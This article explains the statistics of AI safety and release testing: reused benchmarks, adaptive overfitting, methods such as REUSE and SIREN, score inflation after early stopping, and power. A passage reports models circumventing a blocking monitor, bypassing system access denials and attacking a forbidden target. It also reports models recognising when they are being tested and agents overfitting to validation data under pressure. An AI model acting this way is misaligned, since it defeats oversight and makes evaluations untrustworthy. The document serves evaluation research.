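Researchers have reused some benchmarks for years with surprisingly little harm. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models were less accurate on the new images, but those that did better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones too. That same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

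These findings are more reassuring for rankings than for release tests. If every model's error rate is a few points higher on new questions, the ranking may stay the same, but a model with an 8% error rate on a test with a 10% limit may exceed that limit on the new questions. The new images may also have been harder, in which case the drop in accuracy was not due to overfitting.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested one explanation for why reuse does so little damage. They suggest that successful machine-learning strategies are usually short lists of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. A short list can't contain much information about the quirks of a test set.

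Researchers had agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Each agent could see its models' scores on a validation set, which is held back from training and used to compare candidates. Another agent summarised the winning strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then received only this prompt and the training data, and its models largely matched the performance of the original agent's models. In one language-modelling run, the strategy involved about 30 unusual choices, yet a 16-token summary was enough to maintain performance, which dropped only at eight tokens.

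In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. They did at least as well as with full scores, which suggests that developers could give up detailed feedback on a reused test set without losing much.

However, the agents did overfit when they had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents could not reproduce these gains from short prompts. The incentives of a developer under pressure to pass a release test may be closer to those in this experiment than to those in ordinary research, so the good record of academic benchmarks is only limited reassurance.

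One-bit feedback also allows a mathematical guarantee. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 models, Bertran and colleagues calculate that the first score is within 2.4 percentage points of the true value and the score after the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points. The 95% confidence level applies to all the scores together. A more precise calculation can roughly halve these margins for pass/fail questions, but they would still be large for a test with a 10% limit.

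### How REUSE divides the error budget

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, published a method in September for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check the changes on one benchmark. The method, called REUSE, aims to ensure that every change it accepts is a real improvement. It works as follows:

1. The tester draws a fixed set of questions before the search begins and hides it from the proposer, the program that suggests changes.
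2. In each round, the proposer submits one or more candidates. It may use separate development data and the outcomes of earlier rounds.
3. The tester runs each candidate and the current version on the same questions, and counts only those that exactly one of them gets right.
4. The tester applies a paired sign test. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these questions on average, so the tester calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce at least as many wins.
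5. If this probability is below the level set for the round, the candidate replaces the current version. If several candidates qualify, the one with the largest gain does so. The proposer learns only which candidate was promoted, if any.

The last step makes it possible to count everything the proposer could have learned. With one candidate per round, ten rounds can produce at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, histories of promotions and rejections. If the proposer instead saw a score out of 1,000 each round, there could be about 10³⁰ histories. Any given history leads to the same next candidate whichever questions the tester drew, so an ordinary test of that candidate is valid. REUSE therefore splits the error budget across all possible histories.

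In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, each candidate gets this level:

δ = α × *w*ₜ × *v*ₚ / [C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

Here *w*ₜ = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) and *v*ₚ = 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)). These weights divide the budget α among the rounds and the possible numbers of promotions. C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds had promotions. In each of those *p* rounds, any of the *K* candidates could have won, which gives a factor of *K*ᵖ. The remaining factor of *K* covers the candidates in the current round.

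With a budget of 0.05 and one candidate per round, the level in round 5 is 0.05 × 1/30 × 1/2, or about 0.0008, if no earlier candidate was promoted. REUSE uses half of this for the sign test and the other half to calculate a minimum size for the improvement. If the two versions differ on 100 questions, the candidate must win at least 68 of them, compared with 59 in an ordinary 5% test. If one earlier candidate was promoted, there are four possible histories. The level is then about 0.00007, and the candidate needs at least 71 wins.

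Sun and colleagues prove that the chance of any false promotion is at most α, however the proposer responds to the decisions. They also show why the level has to fall as promotions accumulate. A proposer could combine small real improvements with irrelevant quirks, note which combinations were promoted, and then put the successful quirks together in one candidate that does well on the stored questions but is no better in general. For a broad class of tests, this strategy eventually produces a false promotion if the pass marks don't rise fast enough.

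The same reasoning gives a simpler result for a release test that ends at the first pass. Before the fifth attempt, the only possible history is four failures. If the developer learns nothing else about the prompts, its fifth version can't depend on which prompts are in the set. The developer can therefore use one sealed set for every attempt, with the same schedule of levels as for fresh prompts and no further correction.

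The drawback is that the developer doesn't see its scores or the harmful answers, so it would need separate development prompts to find out what to fix. An unusually easy set of test prompts would also help every version, but the 5% limit already allows for this because it applies to the whole procedure, including the draw of the prompts.

### How REUSE performed

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a table of data about forests. The task was to use features such as elevation and soil type to predict whether one kind of tree cover was present. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the prediction software. The researchers ran each method 30 times with 2,000 test examples and 30 times with 10,000. They used another 50,000 examples to estimate whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

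| Method | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Gain in accuracy | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates | 75 | 7.04 points | 71 | 7.19 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 | 6.45 points | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Equal split of the 5% | 0 | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points |

The best-of method accepted whichever candidate improved the score most. With 2,000 examples, 75 of its 390 promotions were false. The equal split divided the 5% budget among all 1,600 comparisons that a run could make, and it avoided false promotions as completely as REUSE did. REUSE's advantage over the equal split was greater statistical power, and most of that advantage disappeared with 10,000 examples.

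The comparison also favours REUSE because REUSE screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and submitted only promising ones to the real test. In a follow-up of ten runs, it used the test set only about four times in 200 rounds. With a single candidate, its first test has a significance level of 1.25%, half of which goes to the sign test. The equal split tested every candidate in every round at a level of about 0.003%.

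When Sun and colleagues made REUSE test one candidate in every round, it accepted an average of 1.0 changes per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. The equal split accepted 1.3 and 6.5, respectively. REUSE's higher power seems to come mainly from screening candidates and testing rarely, and less from its formula. A developer could get some of this benefit by screening its models on development prompts before using an equal split.

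The final test still helped when the screening was poor. In another ten runs, the researchers cut the development data to 500 examples and let weaker candidates through. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement and accepted 47 that did. Without the final test, the same process accepted six false improvements.

The equal split made no false promotions, even though its proposer saw the test scores. This method has no guarantee against adaptive overfitting, so the result fits the evidence that ordinary searches overfit only mildly. The best-of method made many mistakes, but they had little effect. It ended with about the same accuracy as REUSE, and its worst promotion lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

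The experiment did not test safety, and small losses of accuracy are a poor guide to the harm from releasing a dangerous model. REUSE also checks whether a candidate is better than the current version, and a better model could still exceed a fixed limit on harmful answers. The counting argument would work for a fixed limit too, but the experiment provides no evidence about how many safe models would pass such a test.

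### PACE and Statistical Gödel Machines

Two other methods for self-modifying systems take different approaches to reuse:

| Method | Test data | Error limit applies to | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | One small set, reused | Each decision | Each candidate is independent of the questions that test it |
| Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM) | New draws for every attempt | The whole series | The draws are valid after the candidate is frozen |
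| REUSE | One hidden set, reused | The whole series | The proposer learns only the decisions |

PACE uses a betting test that stakes half its capital on each question that only one version gets right, so eight wins in a row are enough to accept a change at the 5% level. In the *PACE* experiment, small language models edited their own instructions and checked the edits on the same 40 maths problems. The researcher had planted one harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. A rule that kept every edit with a higher score accepted 3.4 edits per run for one model, and 42% of them were false improvements when checked on 120 other problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement in each of five runs.

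PACE's guarantee assumes that every question is a fair bet if the candidate is no better than the current version. The bet is no longer fair if the proposer has shaped the candidate around those same 40 problems. The paper acknowledges this and leaves the effect of reuse to experiments. In the Covertype study, Sun and colleagues imitated PACE with an ordinary 5% test for each candidate, which made a few false promotions at both sample sizes, far fewer than the best-of method.

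SGM requires new evidence for every attempt, but Wu and colleagues show that this evidence can come from a fixed pool of questions. Once the candidate is frozen, the tester draws questions at random from the pool, with replacement, and the test is valid even if some of them have appeared before. The guarantee covers only the candidate's performance on that pool. If a developer trained a model to refuse all 10,000 prompts in a pool, SGM would correctly find the model safe on those prompts but would provide no guarantee about new ones.

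### Tests built after training

A tester can avoid the problem for one model by writing the test after training has finished. The model's weights are then fixed, so nobody can have adjusted them to suit the questions, even by accident.

OpenAI did this for some of the alignment tests in its GPT-6 Astra system card. The company published the card on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later to clarify which tests it had built after training. It identifies two:

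- In the Auto-review test, a second model has just blocked an action that the tested model wanted to take. The tested model should stop or find a safer alternative. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.
- In the Warnings test, the obstacle comes from the computer system, such as an error denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

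Astra's improvement on these tests is better evidence of a general change in behaviour than an equal improvement on an old test would be. But the tests cover only two situations, and OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

OpenAI makes a weaker claim about a third test, which gives the model very difficult hacking problems and includes an easier target that it is forbidden to attack. The company developed the test after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which earlier models misbehaved while working on problems from the same benchmark. It says it did not build training environments to target this test or reproduce the incident. But Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and OpenAI doesn't state that it built this test after training ended. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked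 the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. The result suggests that Astra learned something general from its training, though it is less clear that the test was independent of that training.

A test written after one model was trained may already exist when the next model is trained. On 22 September, OpenAI added results for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on slightly updated versions of all three tests. It doesn't say whether those models had finished training before it wrote the original tests. Even if a developer never trains on the prompts, its staff may choose training methods that worked well on them, so later models still depend on the test. A developer therefore needs a supply of new tests, or a sealed set whose results it hardly sees.

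New questions can also show how much a model's score depends on having seen the old ones. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On OpenAI's internal version, which uses flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, its highest success rate was 5.5%. OpenAI believes the first result may be inflated because the model had seen historical flaws in training. Harder problems or different scoring could also explain part of the gap. In a refusal test, having seen the questions in training would make a model look safer than it is.

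Building a test late doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI suggests that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the results can be treated much like those of a test it saw during training. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

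## Does a limit on false passes also limit how far a reported score is inflated?

A published safety test usually gives a verdict and a score. The error budget limits how often an unsafe model passes, but it doesn't limit the gap between the score and the model's true rate of harmful answers. If the score is 5% and the true rate is 9%, a company that expects a million risky prompts will plan for 50,000 harmful answers and get 90,000. A score that is too favorable can also mislead the developer, because the next version will tend to look worse even if its true rate is the same.

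Selection bias is the amount by which a score looks better than the truth because someone chose it for looking good. Even a single test with no early looks produces selection bias if the developer publishes the score only when the model passes. In the 10% example, a model with a true rate of 9% has a 27% chance of passing on 1,000 prompts. When it passes, its score is at most 8.4% and averages 7.9%. The verdict is correct, because 9% is below the limit, but the score is on average about 1.1 points too low. A model with a true rate of 7% passes 96% of the time, so its published scores are on average less than 0.1 points too low.

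Tightening the error limit makes this inflation worse. With a 1% limit, the pass mark falls to 77 harmful answers, and models with a true rate of 9% that pass have an average score of 7.4%. A pass is good evidence that the true rate is below 10%, but weak evidence that it is close to the published score.

### Stopping early

Early looks add to the inflation because a score based on fewer prompts is noisier. Under Pocock's rule, the pass mark after 200 prompts is 5.5%, which allows at most 10 harmful answers. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 9% has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing at that point. If it passes, its published score averages 4.6%, about half the true rate. O'Brien–Fleming makes such early passes much rarer, but any model that passes at its first look has a score of 1.5% or lower.

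The size of the bias depends on which results the average includes. In a simpler test with looks after 500 and 1,000 prompts and Pocock's critical value of 1.875, a model whose true score is 9% passes at the first look about 12% of the time, with an average score of 6.9%. Otherwise it continues to 1,000 prompts, and its final score averages 9.1% because the runs with the lowest scores in the first half have already stopped. The average over all runs is 8.9%, only 0.1 points too low. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) calls bias over some of the possible outcomes conditional, and bias over all of them unconditional.

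Medical researchers have argued about how much this matters in practice. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not but addressed the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk (the risk of an outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

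Of the 91 stopped trials, 69 had a planned stopping rule of the kind that limits false positives, including 22 that used O'Brien–Fleming and 6 that used Pocock. Having a rule made no significant difference to the size of the gap once the researchers allowed for the number of outcome events, such as deaths, in each trial. The large gaps occurred in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. Bassler and colleagues concluded that a formal rule doesn't prevent the bias, and recommended rules that require many events before a trial can stop.

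Several statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), a set of letters to the same journal. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor argued that the comparison was circular. A trial stops early because its observed effect is large, so sorting trials by whether they stopped early is like assigning patients to the treatment group after seeing who recovered. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that bias is a property of a whole procedure, not of a subset of its results. In their view, estimates from trials with stopping rules have negligible bias, and leaving the stopped trials out of a pooled analysis would create bias. Three researchers at the US National Cancer Institute pointed out that one of the comparisons mixed trials of early and advanced breast cancer.

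Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate the benefit. They replied that statisticians can already correct the estimates, though researchers don't use these methods as often as they should. They also argued that a modest bias is a poor reason to keep patients on an inferior treatment. In response, Bassler and colleagues cited a second analysis, which compared the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones. This gave a ratio of 0.85, and they allowed that the best figure might lie between this ratio and the first one.

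Both sides could be right about the two-look example. The procedure's scores are only 0.1 points too low on average, which is the relevant figure for someone who pools every run of every test. But scores from early passes are 2.1 points too low, and this matters more to a customer who reads that a model passed after 500 prompts, because the runs that would balance out the error belong to models that nobody released. The ethical objection is also weaker for AI tests, because running another 500 prompts doesn't deprive a patient of treatment.

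### Correcting the score after an early stop

The ordinary unbiased estimate doesn't help this customer. One way to compute it is to average the possible first-look scores, given the final total. Every run includes the first 500 answers, so their score is unbiased over all runs. But if the test stops at the first look, this estimate is the same as the ordinary score. In the two-look example, early passes would still average 6.9%, and the correction would offset them by raising the average for the other runs from 9.1% to 9.3%.

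A tester can instead correct for the stop itself, by finding the true rate of harmful answers at which models that stop at the first look would, on average, get the observed score. Under the five-look Pocock rule, 8 harmful answers in 200 prompts then give an estimate of about 5.2% instead of 4%. With 9 harmful answers the estimate rises to 7.9%, and with 10, the most the pass mark allows, no true rate fits. Robertson and colleagues note that removing bias often makes an estimate less precise, and this is an extreme case. Some methods accept a little bias in return for a smaller typical error.

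Medical researchers rarely make any correction. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) found that 129 of 143 such trials reported no analysis adjusted for the early stop. Half of the trials stopped after 66 events or fewer. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) summarises a later review of group sequential trials in leading journals. Of the 46 that stopped early, for benefit or other reasons, only three disclosed a correction for bias.

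Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull offered a different remedy in 1989, the repeated confidence interval, which leaves the score alone and widens the interval around it. Robertson, Burnett and colleagues explain the construction in *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (2024). At look *k*, the interval contains every possible true rate *r* that the group sequential test would not reject:

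*I*ₖ = {*r* : |*Z*ₖ(*r*)| < *c*ₖ}

Here *Z*ₖ(*r*) is the number of standard errors between the score and *r*, and *c*ₖ is the critical value for that look. For a model with 10 harmful answers in 200 prompts, an ordinary 90% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.2%, which excludes a true rate of 9%. Replacing the usual critical value of 1.645 with Pocock's 2.122 widens the interval to 2.6% to 9.4%. The wider interval's upper end is below 10% exactly when the model passes, so it can't contradict the verdict, whereas an ordinary interval sometimes does.

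These intervals keep their 90% guarantee whichever planned look the developer stops at, so the stopping rule doesn't have to be rigidly enforced. A confidence sequence extends this guarantee to unlimited looks. However, the 90% applies to all runs together. When a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 9% passes at the first look, the interval contains 9% only if there were exactly 10 harmful answers, which is true of about half of these passes. Such passes are rare enough for the overall guarantee to hold, but they are the results a developer would publish.

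### Choosing the best of several versions

Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 1,000 prompts each, and all ten have a true rate of 10%. Their scores will still differ by chance. The best of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors better than the true rate. With a standard error of 0.95 points, the best checkpoint will therefore score about 8.5% on average, 1.5 points below its true rate. The table shows the approximate average gap for other numbers of equally good checkpoints.

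| Versions tested | 200 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each | 4,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of versions. Going from 10 versions to 100 adds about one standard error, and for large numbers of versions the bias is roughly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of that number. Using four times as many prompts halves both the bias and the standard error.

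Dividing the 5% error budget among the ten checkpoints lowers the pass mark but doesn't change these figures.

Inflation is usually smaller for real checkpoints than in the table. If they all answer the same prompts and mostly give the same answers, chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. With a correlation of 0.9 between their scores, the inflation for ten checkpoints falls from 1.5 points to about 0.5. Inflation is also smaller when one checkpoint is clearly the safest, since chance then has little effect on which one is selected.

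Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint is usually sensible, because part of its lead is real. If the true rates vary between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the same as the standard error, the best of ten will look about 2.1 points better than average but really be about 1 point better. A developer that knows this spread can move the score halfway back towards the average. Goodman and his co-authors recommended this kind of correction, known as shrinkage, for surprisingly large results in medicine. But the developer has to estimate the spread, and an estimate from ten noisy scores will be rough.

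Simultaneous intervals don't require this estimate. An ordinary 95% interval around the best of ten scores misses the true rate about 22% of the time, because any of the ten could have scored high by chance. If the developer uses a 99.5% interval for each checkpoint, there is at least a 95% chance that all ten contain their true rates. The interval for the chosen checkpoint is then valid however the developer chose it. This interval is wider, about ±2.7 points instead of ±1.9, and like the repeated confidence interval, it is still centered on an inflated score.

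Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes the inflation. In the example, the second score would average 10%, however many checkpoints the developer had tried. The retest takes only 1,000 prompts on top of the 10,000 already used. The developer has to publish the second score whatever it is. If it publishes only when the checkpoint passes the retest, the score is again selected, although the bias no longer depends on how many checkpoints were tried. Retesting seems the best remedy for a release test because it gives a plain estimate for the exact model that users will get.

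### SIREN

Developers also choose among ways of using one model, such as different instructions or worked examples. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for reporting results after such a search. In one of its simulations, every candidate had a true accuracy of about 59.6% and the test used 500 questions. The best score overstated accuracy by 1.5 points with three candidates, 3.1 points with ten and 4.0 points with 50. In 94% of comparisons, a team that tried 50 candidates got a higher best score than a team that tried three, although neither had a better system.

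Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished:

1. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and sets aside questions that played no part in the search.
2. SIREN randomly splits these questions into two halves. It uses the scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
3. It uses the other half to calculate the weighted average score of the shortlist.
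4. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. It then calculates a confidence interval that allows for luck in both the weighting and the scoring.

The researchers tried SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. The highest score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it. For maths questions with random search, the highest score correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

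These results make the highest score look more inflated than it was, because they compare it with the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture. In the experiment, that mixture was close to a plain average of the shortlist, since a candidate got only about 10% more weight than one that scored 10 points lower. The best candidate may really have been better than that average. When the researchers compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the gap in the main results therefore seems to come from the two methods estimating different things.

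SIREN's guarantee requires a fixed shortlist, a large number of separate questions, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top candidate breaks the last condition. In another simulation, nominal 95% intervals for that rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when two candidates were nearly tied. A developer releases one checkpoint, not a weighted mixture, so simply retesting that checkpoint on the same separate questions would be more informative for a release test.

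### "SOTA or Luck?"

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, November 2026) corrects scores on public leaderboards. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art".) Its method, RULER, uses the leaderboard's own data to estimate how far the top score is inflated. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, RULER draws 268 at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks the models again on this sample. It then takes the new leader's score on the sample and subtracts that model's score on all 500 tasks. It averages this difference over thousands of draws, scales the average down to the level of noise in 500 tasks, and subtracts the result from the top score. The sample has fewer than 500 tasks so that the extra noise outweighs small gaps between the models, which may themselves be due to luck.

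On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. RULER lowered their scores by 0.9 points. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the top score ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. It exceeded 1 point on 7 of the 14.

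The researchers checked the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, picking the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. Over 200 random splits of each benchmark, the leader's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and RULER reduced this to 0.73. Halving the tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large as on the full benchmark. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes bias but leaves most of the noise.

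A developer could apply the same correction to its own checkpoints if it kept all their scores. But RULER corrects the average inflation at a given rank, so it can't determine how much luck changed a particular model's score. Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias becomes negligible as the number of tasks grows, provided that the tasks are independent random draws and that the models fall into groups with exactly equal ability and clear gaps between them. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, and the researchers warn that the correction can be too small or too large when the true differences between models are about the size of the noise. The correction also doesn't address models whose training data included the tasks, or developers that adjust their entries to suit the benchmark. It covers only the models on the leaderboard, so if a developer tests 20 versions privately and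 submits the best one, the inflation from that choice stays in the score.

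## Should the error budget guard against missed dangers or false alarms?

The null hypothesis determines which mistake an error budget limits. In the release test, the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, so the budget limits false passes. Many tests for dangerous capabilities start from the null hypothesis that the model lacks the capability, so the budget limits false alarms instead.

| Null hypothesis | The budget limits | Stricter marks cause more |
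|---|---|---|
| The model is unsafe | False passes | Failures of safe models |
| The model lacks the dangerous capability | False alarms | Missed dangers |

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices with ten dangerous tasks. Each test has the null hypothesis that the model gives no help, and is run one-sided at the 5% level, so it raises an alarm if the result is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the model helps with none of the tasks and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Dividing the 5% equally among the ten tests, so that each runs at 0.5%, lowers this chance to about 5%, but an alarm then requires a result at least 2.576 standard errors above zero.

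Now suppose the model does help with one of the tasks, and the true effect is 2.5 standard errors. The ordinary test detects it with probability Φ(2.5 − 1.645), or 80%. The correction makes a release test safer, but here it lowers that probability to Φ(2.5 − 2.576), or 47%, so the test misses a real danger more than half the time. The developer would need almost twice as much data for every test to get back to 80%.

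The error rate needs correcting for multiple tests when a single chance result could establish the conclusion. Here, a false alarm on any one of the ten tasks would label the model dangerous, so the chances of a false alarm accumulate. Errors don't accumulate this way in a release test that the model must pass on every task, because one chance pass wouldn't clear it. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European medicines regulator EMEA, makes the same point about drugs: multiple tests inflate the error rate only when someone can choose the most favourable result.

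### How medical trials monitor for harm

The boards that monitor clinical trials check the same data for benefit and harm, but they usually need less evidence to stop for harm. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA notes that a board may recommend ending a trial because of a trend towards harm, even if an equally strong trend towards benefit would not justify stopping. The agency makes an exception when the treatment also seems to be working, because the board may then need a precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit.

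Trials apply this principle very differently. In a trial of a lung treatment, the *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* trial set the harm criterion at an increase in deaths with *p* < 0.01 at either of two interim looks. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, the protocol for a trial of defibrillation methods, required a one-sided *p* < 0.0005 at a single look. A true harm of 2.5 standard errors would meet the first criterion about half the time at a given look, and the second only 21% of the time. For a trial of brain-oxygen monitoring in extremely preterm infants, the *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial* suggests Lan–DeMets boundaries for deaths, a tool that other trials use for benefit.

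Official advice on correcting safety analyses also varies, as *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* points out. The international guideline ICH E9, which the FDA has adopted, says adjustments are appropriate but missing a real effect is usually the greater concern. EMEA calls adjustment "counterproductive" when a company runs many tests to flag possible risks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* requires no adjustment for safety outcomes unless they are a trial's primary outcomes. Its editors accept false-positive rates above 5% because safety data may reveal problems in particular organs, according to the guidelines quoted in *The NEJM Issues New Guidelines on Statistical Reporting* (2019).

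There is also a practical argument against correction. *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis*, a survey of trial statisticians, explains that harms are numerous and hard to define in advance. A tester therefore has no obvious number to divide the budget by, and adding tests for unlikely harms would make the likely ones harder to detect.

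The case for correcting for repeated checks is that false alarms can also hurt patients, because a trial that stops for a harm that isn't real may deny them a useful treatment. The FDA warns that repeated checks can falsely suggest harm as well as benefit. Statisticians have developed tools for this problem. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, a review, found six methods for monitoring specified harms as data accumulate, two of which use alpha-spending functions.

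Much of the disagreement disappears once the test's purpose is clear. EMEA opposes adjusting warning flags for multiple testing, but it expects safety claims that support a drug's approval or labelling to meet the same standard of proof as claims of effectiveness. This seems the right division for AI as well. A developer shouldn't correct its warning tests heavily, but a claim that the model is safe needs full correction for every look and attempt that could have produced it.

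In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach for experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm. They argue that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected results, and planning for 95% power at a 5% significance level. Under the common standard of 80% power, a test misses a real effect of the planned size 20% of the time, four times its false-alarm rate. At 95% power, both rates are 5%, which still favors the developer if a missed danger is much worse.

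### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show safety

A test that finds no significant danger may have been too small to detect it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference.

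However, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial this size would have missed the effect more often than not. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion rates limited their statistical power. When they pooled data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

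To turn such a result into evidence of safety, the tester has to decide in advance how large an effect would be unacceptable. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in performance as an example of a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues' interval rules out an increase that large for completing the core tasks with mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling, so a regulator worried about a doubling should treat the question as open.

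A non-inferiority test builds this decision into the null hypothesis. When a developer compares a new model with an old one, the null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least some margin δ. If *d* is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, the new model passes a 5% test when:

*d* + 1.645 × SE < δ

The left-hand side is the 95% upper confidence bound, so even a pessimistic estimate of the difference has to be smaller than the margin. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 6% of prompts in the test, the new one gives them to 7%, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The conclusion then depends on the number of prompts:

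| Prompts per model | Upper bound on the difference | Significantly worse? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 points | No | No |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | No | No |
| 4,000 | 1.9 points | Yes | Yes |

With 4,000 prompts, the new model is detectably worse than the old one, but by an amount the developer had decided to accept. Over a series of such updates, these small declines can still add up, as in bio-creep. With 100 prompts, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", although the new model might be more than twice as bad.

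Medical researchers make the same mistake. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, a review, describes a trial that reported no significant increase in adverse events. The trial had only 13% power to detect a difference of the size it observed, and its confidence interval allowed for an increase of nearly 7 percentage points.

A margin can also be too lenient. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a paper about image-generating models, fixed its margin before comparing the results and based its decisions on the confidence bound alone. The margin was either half of the improvement from an established method or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever was larger. The standard-error term keeps the margin from becoming unrealistically small, but in a safety test it would allow a larger deterioration when the test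 was noisier. A developer should therefore base the margin on how much harm is acceptable.

Upper bounds are also useful when a test finds no harmful answers. After *n* independent prompts without one, the 95% upper bound on the harmful-answer rate is the value of *r* for which (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the same calculation to an AI evaluation method that made no false detections in 20 cases, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its false-detection rate. That was acceptable only because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a bound of 0.57% for a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a common safety benchmark. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of a clean result on those prompts.

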